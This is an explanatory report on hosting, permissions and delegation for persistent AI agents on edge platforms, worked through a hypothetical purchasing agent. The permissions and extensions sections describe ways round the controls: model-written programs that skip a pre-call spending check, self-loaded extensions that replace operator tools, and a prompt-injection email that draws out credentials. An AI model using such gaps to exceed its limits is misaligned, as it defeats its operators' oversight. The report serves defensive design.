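# Control of and accountability for persistent AI agents hosted on edge platforms

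## What runs on the platform and who can act on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps by calling tools, which are outside functions for tasks such as sending an email or querying a database. Many agents run on one person's computer and stop when that computer sleeps. A persistent agent keeps its identity, memory and unfinished work between sessions and restarts, so it usually runs on another company's machines.

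Some of those machines belong to edge platforms, which are hosting services that run customers' code at many network locations near users. "Edge" here does not mean the user's own phone or laptop. Cloudflare, an American company whose network carries traffic for many websites, has published the most detailed description of how agents run on such a platform. The company is describing its own product, and the cost and speed figures are its own claims.

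In a hypothetical example, a small firm sets up an agent to buy its supplies. The agent reads emails from suppliers and may place orders of up to 500 dollars each and 2,000 dollars a month. It starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. One researches products and prices, and another makes payments. An employee tells the agent what the office needs and otherwise leaves it alone. The firm did not train the language model, does not own the computers the agent runs on and wrote only a little of the code, so several other companies have some control over what the agent does.

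### One wake-up, step by step

Cloudflare would host the purchasing agent in a Durable Object, its unit of computing with its own name and database. Reznykova and Pai explain in *Building agents with OpenAI and Cloudflare’s Agents SDK* that requests to the same name always reach the same object and its memory. Code that uses a new random identifier for each request gets an empty agent every time, which they describe as a common early bug. An agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently", according to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, and the object is usually not running between requests.

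Suppose a supplier emails a quote for printer paper. The host matches the email to the agent's name and starts the object. A web request, a live connection from a browser, a call from another agent or a stored timer would have started it in the same way. This mechanism does not verify that the sender is a real supplier. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI agent workspace* recommends a design in which each of these channels checks a signature, a token or the sender before accepting the event, and the firm has to make sure that its own agent does so.

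The object then loads what it saved earlier, including the list of open orders, the conversation history and the timers it has set. Anything held only in working memory is lost, including unfinished web requests and countdowns that the code started but did not store. An agent's running total of the month's spending, for example, survives only if someone wrote code to save it.

The framework, also called a harness, is the code that runs the agent's loop. It next combines the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, its stored memory and the conversation so far into one long text and sends it to the model, which may run on the host's machines or at another company. The model returns text or a request to use a tool. The framework carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model finishes or reaches a step limit. In the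 example, the model might first look up how much paper is left, then start the research sub-agent to compare prices and finally pass a 180-dollar order to the payment sub-agent. Each sub-agent has its own database. The purchasing agent can go back to sleep while they work, because the host wakes it when one of their timers comes due.

When the turn is over, the framework saves the messages and the agent goes idle. According to Cloudflare's *Lifecycle of a Durable Object*, the host removes the object from memory after 10 seconds without a new event if no request or outside connection is still open, or after 70 to 140 seconds of inactivity if something is still pending. Cloudflare calls the first case hibernation. Before it goes idle, the agent can store a timer, say for Thursday morning, to check whether the paper has arrived. The timer starts the cycle again unless another email comes first.

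Restarts can interrupt the cycle. Cloudflare restarts objects when it updates its own system, when it moves an object to another machine, and when the operator installs new code. It doesn't give the agent's code a last chance to run before a shutdown, reasoning that it could not guarantee one in every case, so the code must save its progress as it goes. Cloudflare's kit for building agents, the Agents SDK, offers checkpoints for this purpose, called fibers, and after a restart the agent resumes from the last one.

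The weak point for an agent that spends money is the gap between taking an action and recording it. Cloudflare warns that if its tool for running an agent's code is interrupted before the code has recorded a result, recovery may repeat a call that already succeeded. The purchasing agent could order $480 worth of toner twice and count only one order against the monthly limit. Programmers can mark a call as unsafe to repeat, or attach a key that lets the receiving service recognise a duplicate, but they have to remember to do so.

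### Project Think and code that the agent writes

Cloudflare combined these parts into a larger design. In *Project Think*, Pai and Reznykova presented it as the next generation of the Agents SDK, with checkpoints, sub-agents, searchable conversation histories and a ready-made framework that joins them. They released it as an experimental preview and say the SDK was already running thousands of agents in production.

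The design gives agents computing capabilities in levels. At the lowest level, the agent can only read and edit stored files. At the next, it can also run JavaScript that the model has just written, inside a sandbox that starts with no network access. Higher levels add public code libraries, then a web browser, and finally a full Linux-style environment with compilers and a command line. The operator, the firm that configures and deploys the agent, chooses the highest level its agent may use. A purchasing agent could do much of its work at the lower levels and would need the browser only for suppliers who take orders through a website.

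Agents built this way can also write their own tools. The model writes a small program and lists the network addresses and files it may use. The framework then loads the program, which remains available after the agent hibernates. If one supplier sends its price list in an awkward format, the purchasing agent could write a tool in March to read it and still be using that tool in September. Pai and Reznykova describe such code as "sandboxed, auditable, and revocable". Someone still has to do the auditing, and a firm that reviewed its agent carefully at launch may have nothing to prompt another review, since the agent acquires the new tool without a new deployment.

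Cloudflare has already deprecated Project Think's original file and code-execution packages in favour of a newer one. An agent moved to the new package starts with an empty workspace unless the operator copies the old files across. Cloudflare has also opened the platform to outside frameworks, including Pi and OpenCode, and has published an experimental version of the loop from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The makers of two other frameworks, Exo and Nanocode, maintain their own connections to Cloudflare. These agents are composable, meaning that an operator assembles them from interchangeable parts, often by different makers.

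### Why idle agents pile up

Cloudflare's main commercial argument is that agents spend most of their time waiting for a person, a model or another service, while a conventional server costs the same whether it is busy or idle. In the company's example, 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time would need 10,000 conventional servers running constantly, whereas about 100 Durable Objects would be active at any moment.

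The calculation, 10,000 multiplied by 0.01, gives an average and assumes that the agents wake at different times. Cloudflare's sample code sets a deadline check for nine each morning, and if every agent kept that schedule, all 10,000 would start together. The comparison is also with the most wasteful alternative, one permanently running server per agent. Scaling to zero when idle is not unique to Cloudflare, since Microsoft (2026) describes its hosted agents as doing the same, with their files preserved.

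The low cost of agents affects how many of them people create. Pai and Reznykova put the marginal cost of a new agent at "effectively zero" and suggest one agent per customer, per task or per email thread. The low cost also gives people little reason to remove old agents. Cloudflare advises operators who might want an agent again to mark it as complete and let it hibernate, because it costs nothing when idle.

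A permanently running server produces a monthly bill, which eventually leads someone to ask what the server is for. A hibernating agent doesn't prompt that question, because a Durable Object incurs charges only while it is active, or idle but unable to hibernate, according to the August 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Lifecycle of a Durable Object*. An agent marked as complete can still wake, because the mark is only an entry in its own database and stored timers survive hibernation. Cloudflare's sample code for permanently shutting down an agent cancels each timer separately and then destroys the object. If the employee who looked after the purchasing agent leaves the firm and nobody takes those steps, a supplier's email will still wake the agent, and it may still spend 2,000 dollars a month. The claim that cheap hibernation leads to unattended agents is an inference from prices and design.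 Testing it would require counts of dormant agents with no active owner, which the hosts are best placed to make.

### How other hosts differ

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also host agents, and their documentation describes rather different arrangements.

| | Cloudflare Durable Objects | AWS AgentCore (microVMs) | Microsoft Foundry hosted agents | Anthropic Claude Managed Agents |
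|---|---|---|---|---|
| What persists | The agent's database, until code destroys it | Nothing by default; file storage and a memory service are optional | Session files for up to 30 days; conversation history separately | Transcripts, sandbox state and outputs on Anthropic's servers; transcripts until the customer deletes them |
| When idle | Leaves memory after 10 seconds, or after 70–140 if work is pending | Stops after 15 minutes by default | Computing stops after 15 minutes; files return on resumption | Resumes after a pause |
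| Identity | A name that routes requests to the agent | A workload identity, created at deployment | An account of its own in the Microsoft Entra directory | A reference number for the configuration, reused across sessions |
| Isolation | One object and database per agent | One small virtual machine per session | One sandbox per session | A sandbox at Anthropic or on the customer's own infrastructure |

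Agents on AWS are temporary by default, unlike those on Cloudflare. AWS's *microVMs* explains that each session gets its own small virtual machine, which lasts for at most eight hours, and that AWS wipes its memory afterwards. The session's reference number can outlive the machine. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* says that a later request under the same number starts a fresh machine, and that earlier files return only if the operator has set up storage for them. An agent therefore persists on AWS only if its operator arranges it. AWS has since added a new type of computing with sessions of up to 14 days, as InfoQ (2026) reported. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* lets operators set an idle limit of 14 days there, compared with eight hours on the small virtual machines. Microsoft falls between Cloudflare and AWS, with a 30-day limit that its *Manage hosted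 agent sessions* confirms.

In these documents, "identity" can mean either an address or a credential. A Durable Object's name is an address. It determines which agent receives a message but doesn't show an outside service who is calling. The Entra account that Microsoft creates for each agent is a credential. The agent uses it to sign in to other services, and an administrator can assign roles to it as they would to an employee's account. AWS also creates an identity when an operator deploys an agent, and the agent can then act either with a user's permission or on its own authority. A supplier who receives an order from an agent may not be able to tell from either kind of identity which firm placed it.

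The platforms also separate agents differently. AWS and Microsoft isolate each session, so two employees who talk to the purchasing agent would normally do so in separate machines with separate files. Cloudflare isolates each object. If the firm gives the whole office one purchasing agent, everything anyone tells it goes into the same database, but if it creates one agent per employee, each agent has its own. AWS's virtual machines keep sessions apart, but AWS does not enforce which user a session belongs to. The operator's own software has to keep that record, and a mistake there could put one employee into another's conversation even if every machine worked as designed. All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, which do not establish whose isolation holds up best under attack.

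### The parties and their levers

Seven parties can act on the purchasing agent or be affected by it. The model developer trained the language model. The framework author wrote the loop that sends input to the model and carries out its requests. The host runs the machines. In Reznykova and Pai's division of the work, the framework handles planning and tool use, and the host supplies location, identity, memory and execution. The firm is the operator, and the employee for whom the agent buys paper is the user. Tool providers, such as the payment company, run the services that the agent calls. The affected outsider, such as a supplier who ships goods for an order that nobody wanted, has no part in running the agent.

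The table shows what each party can normally change, see and switch off. Some entries, including the host's and the model developer's power to close an account, are inferred from where each part runs rather than taken from any company's documentation.

| Party | Can change | Can see | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and its behaviour | Text sent to the model, if the developer serves it | Access to the model; the customer's account with it |
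| Framework author | The loop's code, in releases that the operator installs | Nothing by default | Support for a component |
| Host | The runtime, its time limits and the agent's location | Platform logs; stored memory is within its technical reach | Any running agent; the operator's account |
| Operator | Choice of model, code, instructions, tools, credentials, memory | Memory, conversations and the logs that it keeps or the host supplies | Timers, tools, credentials, the whole agent |
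| User | The task, and the permissions that he or she has granted | Whatever the operator displays | Those permissions; a running task, if the operator provides a way |
| Tool provider | What the tool does and returns | Calls to its own tool | The agent's credential or account for that tool |
| Affected outsider | Only the text that he or she sends to the agent | His or her own dealings with it | Nothing on the agent's side |

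The operator's row is the longest, but the operator depends on others for most of what it lists. In Cloudflare's recommended design, credentials for models and tools stay in platform services, outside the agent's workspace and hidden from the model. Requests to models go through a relay called AI Gateway, which logs them. Calls to company tools go through a portal that also keeps a log. The portal is built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by other parties. To find out what its agent did last month, the operator would consult records held by its host.

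The host also decides how long an agent may run, and can change this without editing the agent's code. Cloudflare's *Outbound connections keep Durable Objects alive* (19 June 2026) announced that an open outgoing connection would from then on prevent eviction. Until then, the host could evict an agent while it was receiving a model's answer. The change was welcome for most customers.

Framework developers change agents more slowly, by releasing new versions, but some of those versions are hard to undo. Once an agent's conversations have run on version 1.5 of Pi, version 1.4 can no longer read them, so an operator who dislikes the new version cannot simply reinstall the old one and keep the agent's recent history. Cloudflare tells operators to fix problems with further changes instead of returning to the earlier version.

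How much the model developer sees depends on where the model runs. The developer may see nothing when the host runs an openly released model on its own machines. If the developer serves the model itself, every supplier email the agent forwards passes through the developer's servers.

Sometimes one company fills several rows. In its managed product, Anthropic develops the model, writes the framework and runs the service. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says that the company stores session transcripts until the customer deletes them and that the product does not qualify for its zero-data-retention option. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents it as an advantage that the framework "evolves alongside the model", which saves the customer maintenance and also means that Anthropic can change both. Two companies can also host a single agent. In the arrangement that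 Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes, the loop runs at Anthropic while the tools run in a sandbox at Cloudflare or another provider, so each host holds only part of the record.

### Control and legal responsibility

The table covers technical control, not who must pay when an agent orders the wrong thing, and the companies' own terms often separate control from liability. Microsoft can withdraw computing power from any agent it hosts, yet it tells customers in its documentation that they use outside models, servers and agents at their own risk, and that it has "no responsibility to you or others" in relation to them. This is Microsoft's position, and a court might disagree, especially where the injured person never agreed to any terms.

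A party can also be accountable for an agent's actions while having little control over them. The small firm might well owe a supplier for 480 dollars' worth of toner even though it cannot inspect the model that chose the toner, cannot prevent the host from restarting the agent halfway through an order, and learns of the purchase when the boxes arrive.

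## How an agent is given permissions

Before the purchasing agent can order paper, an outside service has to accept its requests. The firm could arrange this with an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove that it may use the service. Keys are easy to set up, but many give access to far more than one task requires. In *How we're rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS*, Rhea, the company's chief information officer, describes a member of the sales staff who had built an application with AI and then asked for keys to about a dozen of the company's main record systems, plus administrator rights to the system that publishes code. Many more requests followed.

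Cloudflare's own keys vary widely in how much access they give. The oldest kind, the global API key, gives full access to a user's account. An operator can instead create a token and attach a policy to it. *Securing non-human identities* (Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley) divides such a policy into a principal, a role and a scope. The principal is the person, program or agent that receives the permission, the role sets the actions it may take, and the scope sets where it may take them. The scope used to be either the whole account or a zone, which is one website's domain and its settings. In some of its products, Cloudflare now also offers resource-scoped roles, which can cover a single internal application, for example.

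A narrow token must still be kept secret, because anyone who copies it can use it. Hutchings and colleagues cite a count by the security company GitGuardian of more than 28 million secrets published in public code repositories in one year. Agents can also leak tokens through prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. For example, a supplier's email could ask for the agent's credentials, and a model with the token in its context might send it.

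A capability is a reference that lets an agent use one resource in stated ways without revealing the credential behind it. If an agent has only a capability for a firm's invoice list, its code cannot address the payroll, whereas a key to the firm's accounting system might let it read both.

### Cloudflare OS and its Gatekeepers

Employees at Cloudflare use its workplace platform, Cloudflare OS, to give tasks to agents and build small applications. The company released the platform's code publicly in the summer of 2026. Cloudflare built the platform around capabilities, and Jones and Carter write in *Cloudflare OS* that every agent and application on it starts with no access to anything.

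Suppose the purchasing agent ran there and needed the firm's open invoices. It would request access to them, and a person would grant or refuse it. If the person granted access, the code the model writes would receive an object with a fixed set of operations, which Jones and Carter call a typed binding. In their example, the object represents a software project, and the agent's code uses it to retrieve one team's open issues.

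A Gatekeeper sits between the object and the outside service, and is written for that service. The Gatekeeper logs in, keeps the credential and passes on only the operations that its policy allows. For GitHub, a site where programmers store code, it could let an agent read the issues in one repository but not the source code, hide certain fields, limit how often the agent sends requests, and require a person's approval before the agent merges a change. It also records what the agent has read, which matters when the agent shares its work.

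Cloudflare OS also switches off general network access for the server code that agents write, and runs the browser code in a sandbox with the same restriction. The design depends on this because otherwise the agent's code could read the invoices through the Gatekeeper and send them to any address on the internet, even without seeing the credential.

An MCP server can hide a credential too, but a Gatekeeper can restrict access more precisely because its author knows the service and can distinguish one repository or one column of a table from another. Jones and Carter argue that a list of permitted MCP tools does not determine which records the agent will see through them, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS* (2026) adds that MCP connections in practice often give broad access to whole systems. However, somebody has to write a Gatekeeper for each service and judge which operations are dangerous, and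 a mistake there affects every agent that uses it.

A person can also give an agent more permissions than its work requires. Kenton Varda, the platform's lead architect, claims that an application on it cannot accidentally leak itself to an attacker. InfoQ's editor warned in a note on this claim that other risks may apply, including misconfigured Gatekeeper grants. Cloudflare reports that its own staff's use of the platform involved over 4,000 applications and tools in 30 days, but it has not published how many of the grants behind them were broader than necessary.

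Rhea sets two limits for grants inside Cloudflare. An agent should never have more access than the person using it, and it should have only the access it needs. If the office employee may approve invoices of up to 20,000 dollars, the first limit would allow the purchasing agent to do so as well, but the second would restrict it to 500 dollars.

### What each level of computing adds

Permission to use a service is separate from permission to run programs. Project Think handles programs through the five computing levels described earlier, which Pai and Reznykova call an execution ladder. Each level keeps the powers of those below it.

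| Tier | What the agent receives | What it can newly do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A store of files that survives restarts | Read, write, search and compare documents |
| 1 | A JavaScript sandbox without network access | Run programs that the model has just written |
| 2 | Packages from npm, a public library of code | Run programs that strangers wrote |
| 3 | A web browser under the agent's control | Visit websites, click, fill in forms and take screenshots |
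| 4 | A full computing environment with the operator's chosen software | Copy code repositories, compile and test software, run ordinary command-line programs |

Tier 0 lets the purchasing agent keep a price list, and Tier 1 lets it work out which of 40 offers is cheapest per sheet. At Tier 2 it could import a package that reads spreadsheets, but the firm would be relying on the package's developers. The sandbox limits what a malicious package could reach, but the package could still falsify the prices it extracts.

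Tier 3 is a larger change because a browser can use services that have no Gatekeeper. If the agent is logged in to a supplier's website, it can do whatever that account can do, which may include changing the delivery address. According to Cloudflare's *Tools*, by default a new browser session starts for each run and closes afterwards, but an operator can choose a named session that stays open. Such a session could preserve a login, giving the agent broad and long-lived access. At Tier 4, files pass in both directions between the full environment and the agent's own store, so a faulty program could alter the price list that the agent uses the next day.

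The tier alone is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. A Tier 1 agent with a capability to pay suppliers can spend the month's budget, while a Tier 2 agent with no capabilities can do little outside its own files.

Default permissions matter because many operators will keep them. Cloudflare documented that an earlier version of Think, the framework that came with the project, gave every agent a tool for running shell commands, with network access off unless the operator turned it on. Scripts supplied with an agent's skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, could read the agent's files but not change them. The current version has dropped the built-in shell tool, so the model cannot run commands until the operator adds a way to do so.

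### When two tools replace thousands

Operators commonly restrict an agent by listing the tools it may call. This works when each tool does one narrow thing. If a purchasing agent has separate tools for reading prices and placing orders, an operator can let it read prices but not buy by leaving the ordering tool off the list.

Cloudflare's MCP server for its own services has only two tools. An agent uses "search" to find an operation and "execute" to run code that performs it. Cloudflare chose this design because a model has to read the description of every tool it might use. Pai and Reznykova estimate that the two descriptions take up about 1,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process), while a separate tool for each operation would take up about 1.17 million.

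A list of allowed tools is almost useless as a restriction when one tool, "Execute", covers both reading a setting and deleting a website's records. The operator can only allow everything that the agent's credential permits or block all useful work. Access therefore has to be limited at the resource. If the credential permits only reading, and only for one website, the service will reject a deletion no matter which tool or program sent it. Resource-scoped roles and Gatekeepers become more important as tools become more general.

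The framework itself can have a similar gap. Think lets an operator write a check that runs before tool calls, which could enforce the 500-dollar limit. But Cloudflare warns that a call skips this check if it comes from a program that the model has written and run through the agent's command-running tool. The purchasing agent could then place a 900-dollar order without triggering the check.

Cloudflare treats tools that need a person's approval more strictly. The command-running tool does not make them available to the model's programs, while a separate code-execution tool does but pauses the program until someone approves the call. The code-execution tool cannot tell in advance whether a conditional rule applies, so if the rule is to ask only about orders above 200 dollars, it asks about every order, which is safe but tedious. A firm that wants an exact limit could put it in the ordering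 tool's code, which runs however the tool is called, or in the payment service, where the agent cannot replace it.

### Extensions that the agent writes for itself

Agents can write their own tools, which Cloudflare calls extensions. Each extension comes with a manifest, a short declaration of its name and the permissions requested for it. In an example from Pai and Reznykova, the manifest for a GitHub extension lists permission to contact GitHub's address and to read and change the agent's files. Since the model writes both the extension and the manifest, someone other than the model should decide whether the requested permissions are reasonable.

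Cloudflare's current documentation describes a tool called load_extension, which lets the model load code it has written and use the new tools on its next turn. The same document explains how to require approval for other tools, but describes no approval step for load_extension. The model can load extensions only if the operator has supplied the loading component and added the tool. After that, on the documented path, the model both requests the extension's permissions and puts them into effect.

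For stricter control, operators can write extensions themselves and declare them in the agent's code, so that a person sees each manifest before the agent starts. They could probably also require approval for load_extension, using the setting that Think offers for ordinary tools, although the documentation gives no example of this.

A reviewer who took the manifest literally could approve more network access than they realized. In at least one published version of the package, the manifest's list of network addresses only records the author's intention. An extension that lists no addresses gets no network access, but one that lists a single supplier's website can reach every address available to the program that loaded it.

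Another risk is that in Think, an extension's tool replaces an operator's tool of the same name. Think names an extension's tool by joining the extension's name to the tool's, so an extension called "budget" with a tool called "check" would replace an operator's tool called "budget_check". This is an inference from the documented rules, not a reported attack, but it is another reason to keep the spending limit outside the agent.

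Because Think enforces network access, the firm could let the purchasing agent load extensions that request no network access and send every other manifest to a person for review. This would be a workable compromise, since code that reads a supplier's awkward price list needs no network.

### Credentials for the user and the agent

Gatekeepers protect the firm's side of a transaction, but the supplier needs to know whether the agent acts for the firm and whether the firm authorised this kind of order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outside services to check both.

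They build on two standards that already support much of the web. OAuth 2.0 lets a person authorise one service to use data held by another, as when a calendar application reads flight times from an airline account. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is, supplied by an identity provider such as Google. South and colleagues extend these standards to agents with three digital credentials, or tokens:

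- The user's ID token identifies the person. It is the same token that an ordinary login produces.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities, limitations and links to other systems.
- The delegation token records that this person has authorised this agent, and can also state the purpose and the limits.

The user first logs in to the identity provider and registers the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and sets conditions such as an expiry date. Before accepting an order from the agent, a supplier can check the signature and confirm that the tokens belong together. Someone who stole the agent-ID token could not place an order without a valid delegation as well.

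Deciding what to write in the delegation is harder. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which sets the actions or workflows an agent may carry out, from resource scoping, which sets the information, services and tools it may use. For example, "buy office supplies" is a task scope, and "send orders to these six suppliers" is a resource scope. Ordinary software can enforce the supplier list exactly, but someone has to interpret the task scope, for instance to decide whether a coffee machine counts as an office supply.

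South and colleagues therefore want software to enforce machine-readable limits on resources, which users first describe in plain language. A language model turns the user's instruction into formal rules, and the user corrects and approves them before the software applies them. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to work in a project's folders but not in those containing financial material. The model lists the project's folders and explicitly bans one called "financials2023". If another folder called "invoices" also held financial material, the user would have to notice that the ban didn't cover it.

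South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers overlook subtle errors, especially in long policies. A policy also goes out of date when the firm adds new folders or suppliers, and an attacker could use prompt injection against the model that writes the rules to obtain permissions the user never intended. South and colleagues leave it to later work to test how accurately models translate users' instructions into rules, so their proposal rests on a design argument rather than measured results.

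The argument for resource limits is that they hold even when someone has tricked the model. If the payment service accepts only six suppliers, for example, the agent cannot pay a seventh. But these limits do little to prevent bad choices within the permitted resources, such as buying the wrong toner from an approved supplier.

Using an identity provider also reduces privacy, because the provider handles the logins and could track an agent's activity across services. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, the W3C's Verifiable Credentials, which a holder can present directly to a service, disclosing only the facts that the service needs. Services have less experience with these credentials, and features such as revocation would take more work to provide at scale.

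### Agents that open accounts and spend money

Companies have since released products with similar parts. Cloudflare OS applies limits to individual resources within an organisation, and a protocol that Cloudflare designed with the payments company Stripe uses a trusted login to confirm the user's identity across companies. Cloudflare (2026) says the protocol builds on existing components, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and payment tokens. It doesn't mention a separate identity token for the agent or a delegation signed by the user, so the protocol resembles the 2025 proposal but doesn't implement it.

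The protocol, announced on 30 April 2026, lets an agent open an account with a service provider, buy what it needs and put software online. The user logs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build. The agent then goes through three stages:

1. In discovery, it reads a catalogue of available services and chooses among them.
2. In authorisation, Stripe confirms the user's identity to the provider. Cloudflare creates an account if the user's email address has none, or asks the user to grant access to an existing one. It then returns credentials that the agent can use.
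3. In payment, Stripe gives the provider a token with which to bill the user. The agent never receives the card number.

A person must still accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and must add a payment method if Stripe has none on file. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that people perform in practice: logging in to Stripe, accepting the terms, providing billing details and making decisions about merging code. The user doesn't have to approve each purchase.

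Stripe limits the agent's spending to 100 dollars a month with each provider by default, so an agent that signed up with ten providers could spend 1,000 dollars a month in total. Users can raise the cap and then set budget alerts on their Cloudflare account.

The agent also receives an API token for the Cloudflare account, but the announcement does not specify which actions the token allows. A spending limit would not prevent an agent with a broad token from overwriting a working website, because doing so might cost nothing.

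A commenter quoted by InfoQ noticed that in Cloudflare's own demonstration, the user asked for the web address superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. The agent had permission to buy a web address, but neither that permission nor the spending cap ensured that it bought the right one. Patrick Hughes, a developer also quoted by InfoQ, describes an agent that repeats a failing request overnight and turns a 5-dollar task into a 400-dollar bill. The default cap should stop a single provider's charges at 100 dollars. Hughes also recommends a firm limit on each run, which would stop the agent much sooner.

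### A policy for the purchasing agent

The firm could write its agent's permissions in a few lines and decide where to enforce each one. In this example, it has a Gatekeeper for its mailbox and another for payments.

| Permission | Where the firm enforces it |
|---|---|
| Read the purchasing mailbox and no other | Mail Gatekeeper |
| Order from the six approved suppliers, for delivery to the office | Payment Gatekeeper |
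| Spend at most 500 dollars per order and 2,000 dollars per calendar month | Payment Gatekeeper, which keeps its own total |
| Add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details only with the office manager's approval | Payment Gatekeeper |
| Load self-written extensions only if they request no network access; send others to the operator | The tool that loads extensions |
| Buy only office supplies that an employee has requested | The agent's instructions |
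| Stop using all these permissions on 31 December unless the firm renews them | Both Gatekeepers |

Suppose an employee asks for printer paper on 12 May, when the agent has spent 1,100 dollars that month. The agent chooses an approved supplier and submits an order for 180 dollars. The payment Gatekeeper checks the supplier, the delivery address and the amount, calculates a new total of 1,280 dollars and sends the order.

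On 26 May the total has reached 1,600 dollars, and the agent submits a 480-dollar order for toner. The supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit for one order, but the Gatekeeper refuses because the new total, 2,080 dollars, would exceed the limit on the total. It would also refuse if the supplier's email had caused the model to act as if the firm had raised the limit, because the Gatekeeper takes its limits from the policy and does not read the email.

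Keeping the total in the Gatekeeper also helps with the interrupted orders described earlier. If the agent restarts and sends the same 480-dollar order twice, the Gatekeeper counts 960 dollars, whatever the agent has recorded. But it would not detect that the second order was a mistake unless the request carried a key marking it as a duplicate.

The policy has gaps that could let an agent make improper purchases, either deliberately or by mistake. It could buy a 900-dollar printer in two payments of 450 dollars if the supplier agreed to split the bill. It could also order toner for a printer that the office no longer owns, because only the agent's instructions forbid it.

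## How authority passes to sub-agents and tools

The purchasing agent starts a research sub-agent and a payment sub-agent, and both call tools. Each of these steps is a delegation, in which one party passes some of its authority to another that acts for it. That authority can grow from one delegation to the next unless someone restricts it. The policy for the purchasing agent, however, treats it as one program with one set of permissions.

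### Five layers and two graphs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parties to an agent's action in five layers. The paper reviews 89 sources and reports no new experiments.

| Layer | Party | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human user | The employee who asks for paper |
| 1 | The operator | The firm |
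| 2 | The orchestrator, an agent that plans the task and starts others | The purchasing agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents | The research and payment sub-agents |
| 4 | Tool endpoints, the services that carry out actions | The mailbox and the payment service |

Authority starts with a person at Layer 0 and passes down. The operator can forbid something the user asks for, and some users may lack permission for tools the operator has connected. The host and the model developer have no layer, although either may be able to stop the agent.

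Surapani and colleagues also distinguish two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who gave it to them. The provenance graph records where each piece of information came from and where it can go. The firm's mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and because outsiders write the messages in it.

They argue that a checkpoint should consult both graphs before every tool call to establish whether the chain of delegation allows the action and whether the content that prompted it came from a source entitled to do so. The payment Gatekeeper described earlier checks only the delegation, since it has no record of what prompted the payment request.

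### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may shrink but never grow as one party passes it to the next. Let U be the set of actions that the employee may take, P the set that the firm's policy allows, and G the set that the employee granted for this task. A sub-agent's scope, S, must lie within the overlap of all three:

S ⊆ U ∩ P ∩ G

If the sub-agent starts another agent, the new agent's scope must lie within S.

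Suppose the employee may approve invoices of up to $20,000, the firm limits the agent to $500 per order, and the employee has asked for printer paper costing at most $200. The payment sub-agent may order $180 of paper but not $480 of toner, even though the employee's authority and the firm's policy would both allow the toner order. The research sub-agent only needs to read prices, so its scope should not include payments.

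Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a task grant (G) as part of the user's authority (U), limited by the organisation's policy (P). G therefore lies within U and P when the employee makes the grant, but the firm should still check all three at each call because it may since have lowered the employee's limit or changed its policy.

The rule is easy to break when a sub-agent has its own credentials. If the firm gives the payment sub-agent a credential for orders of up to 500 dollars, the sub-agent can spend that much whatever the purchasing agent tells it, because its authority comes directly from the firm. The 200-dollar limit is then only an instruction in a message, and the credential does not enforce it.

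Some tokens can carry the limit themselves. Any holder of a token called a macaroon can add conditions to it. The purchasing agent could take a macaroon that allows orders of up to 500 dollars, add "at most 200 dollars, for this task, until noon", and pass it to the payment sub-agent. The cryptography prevents anyone further down the chain from widening the permission, but the payment service must understand the conditions to enforce them. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that combines such tokens with automatic selection of a scope to match the task. If the initial scope is too wide, the tokens can't correct it.

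A limit can also disappear when software translates it from one form to another. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. It then issues a credential that permits the agent to send mail but doesn't specify the summary or the recipient. The mail service accepts the credential and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang require, as another subset rule, that the credentials and checks allow only effects that the approved policy allows. Software can test this if the policy and the tools' effects are described precisely enough and no call can bypass the checks. Writing and maintaining those descriptions remains an open problem for services whose code the operator cannot inspect.

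### Tracing a permission back to a person

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose working out an agent's permissions each time it makes a request. Their framework adds a graph of people, agents, resources and delegations to an organisation's existing access rules. An agent may open a folder, for example, only if a chain of valid delegations leads to it from a person who may open the folder, and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the folder.

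In the framework's example, Bob delegates authority to an agent for one hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering department's scope. The agent can open an engineering folder that Bob may view. It loses access when the hour ends or when someone removes the session from the scope, and nobody has to find and cancel a token. Other delegations can require a condition, such as a connection from inside the company's network, or limit how many times agents may pass the authority on.

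Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent receives a permission only if some human holds it, a valid chain connects that human to the agent, and the agent has a session in a compatible scope. The proof requires six conditions on how the organisation sets up the graph, including that the people at the start of a chain hold the permission themselves and that agents form a separate category from people. When running, the framework also relies on a central system that everyone trusts, and every request must pass through a checkpoint.

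The proof doesn't establish that each delegation is narrower than the one before, because Ibrahim and Li leave it to whoever writes the policy to define "narrower". Sums of money are simple to compare, but it is harder to decide whether "printing costs" is narrower than "office supplies".

The theorem also requires only that the agent's authority traces back to some authorised human. If Alice and Bob both delegate to one purchasing agent, then under the theorem as stated, Alice's permission could justify a request the agent makes for Bob. This is an inference from the published rules. A firm could avoid the problem by giving each employee a separate agent.

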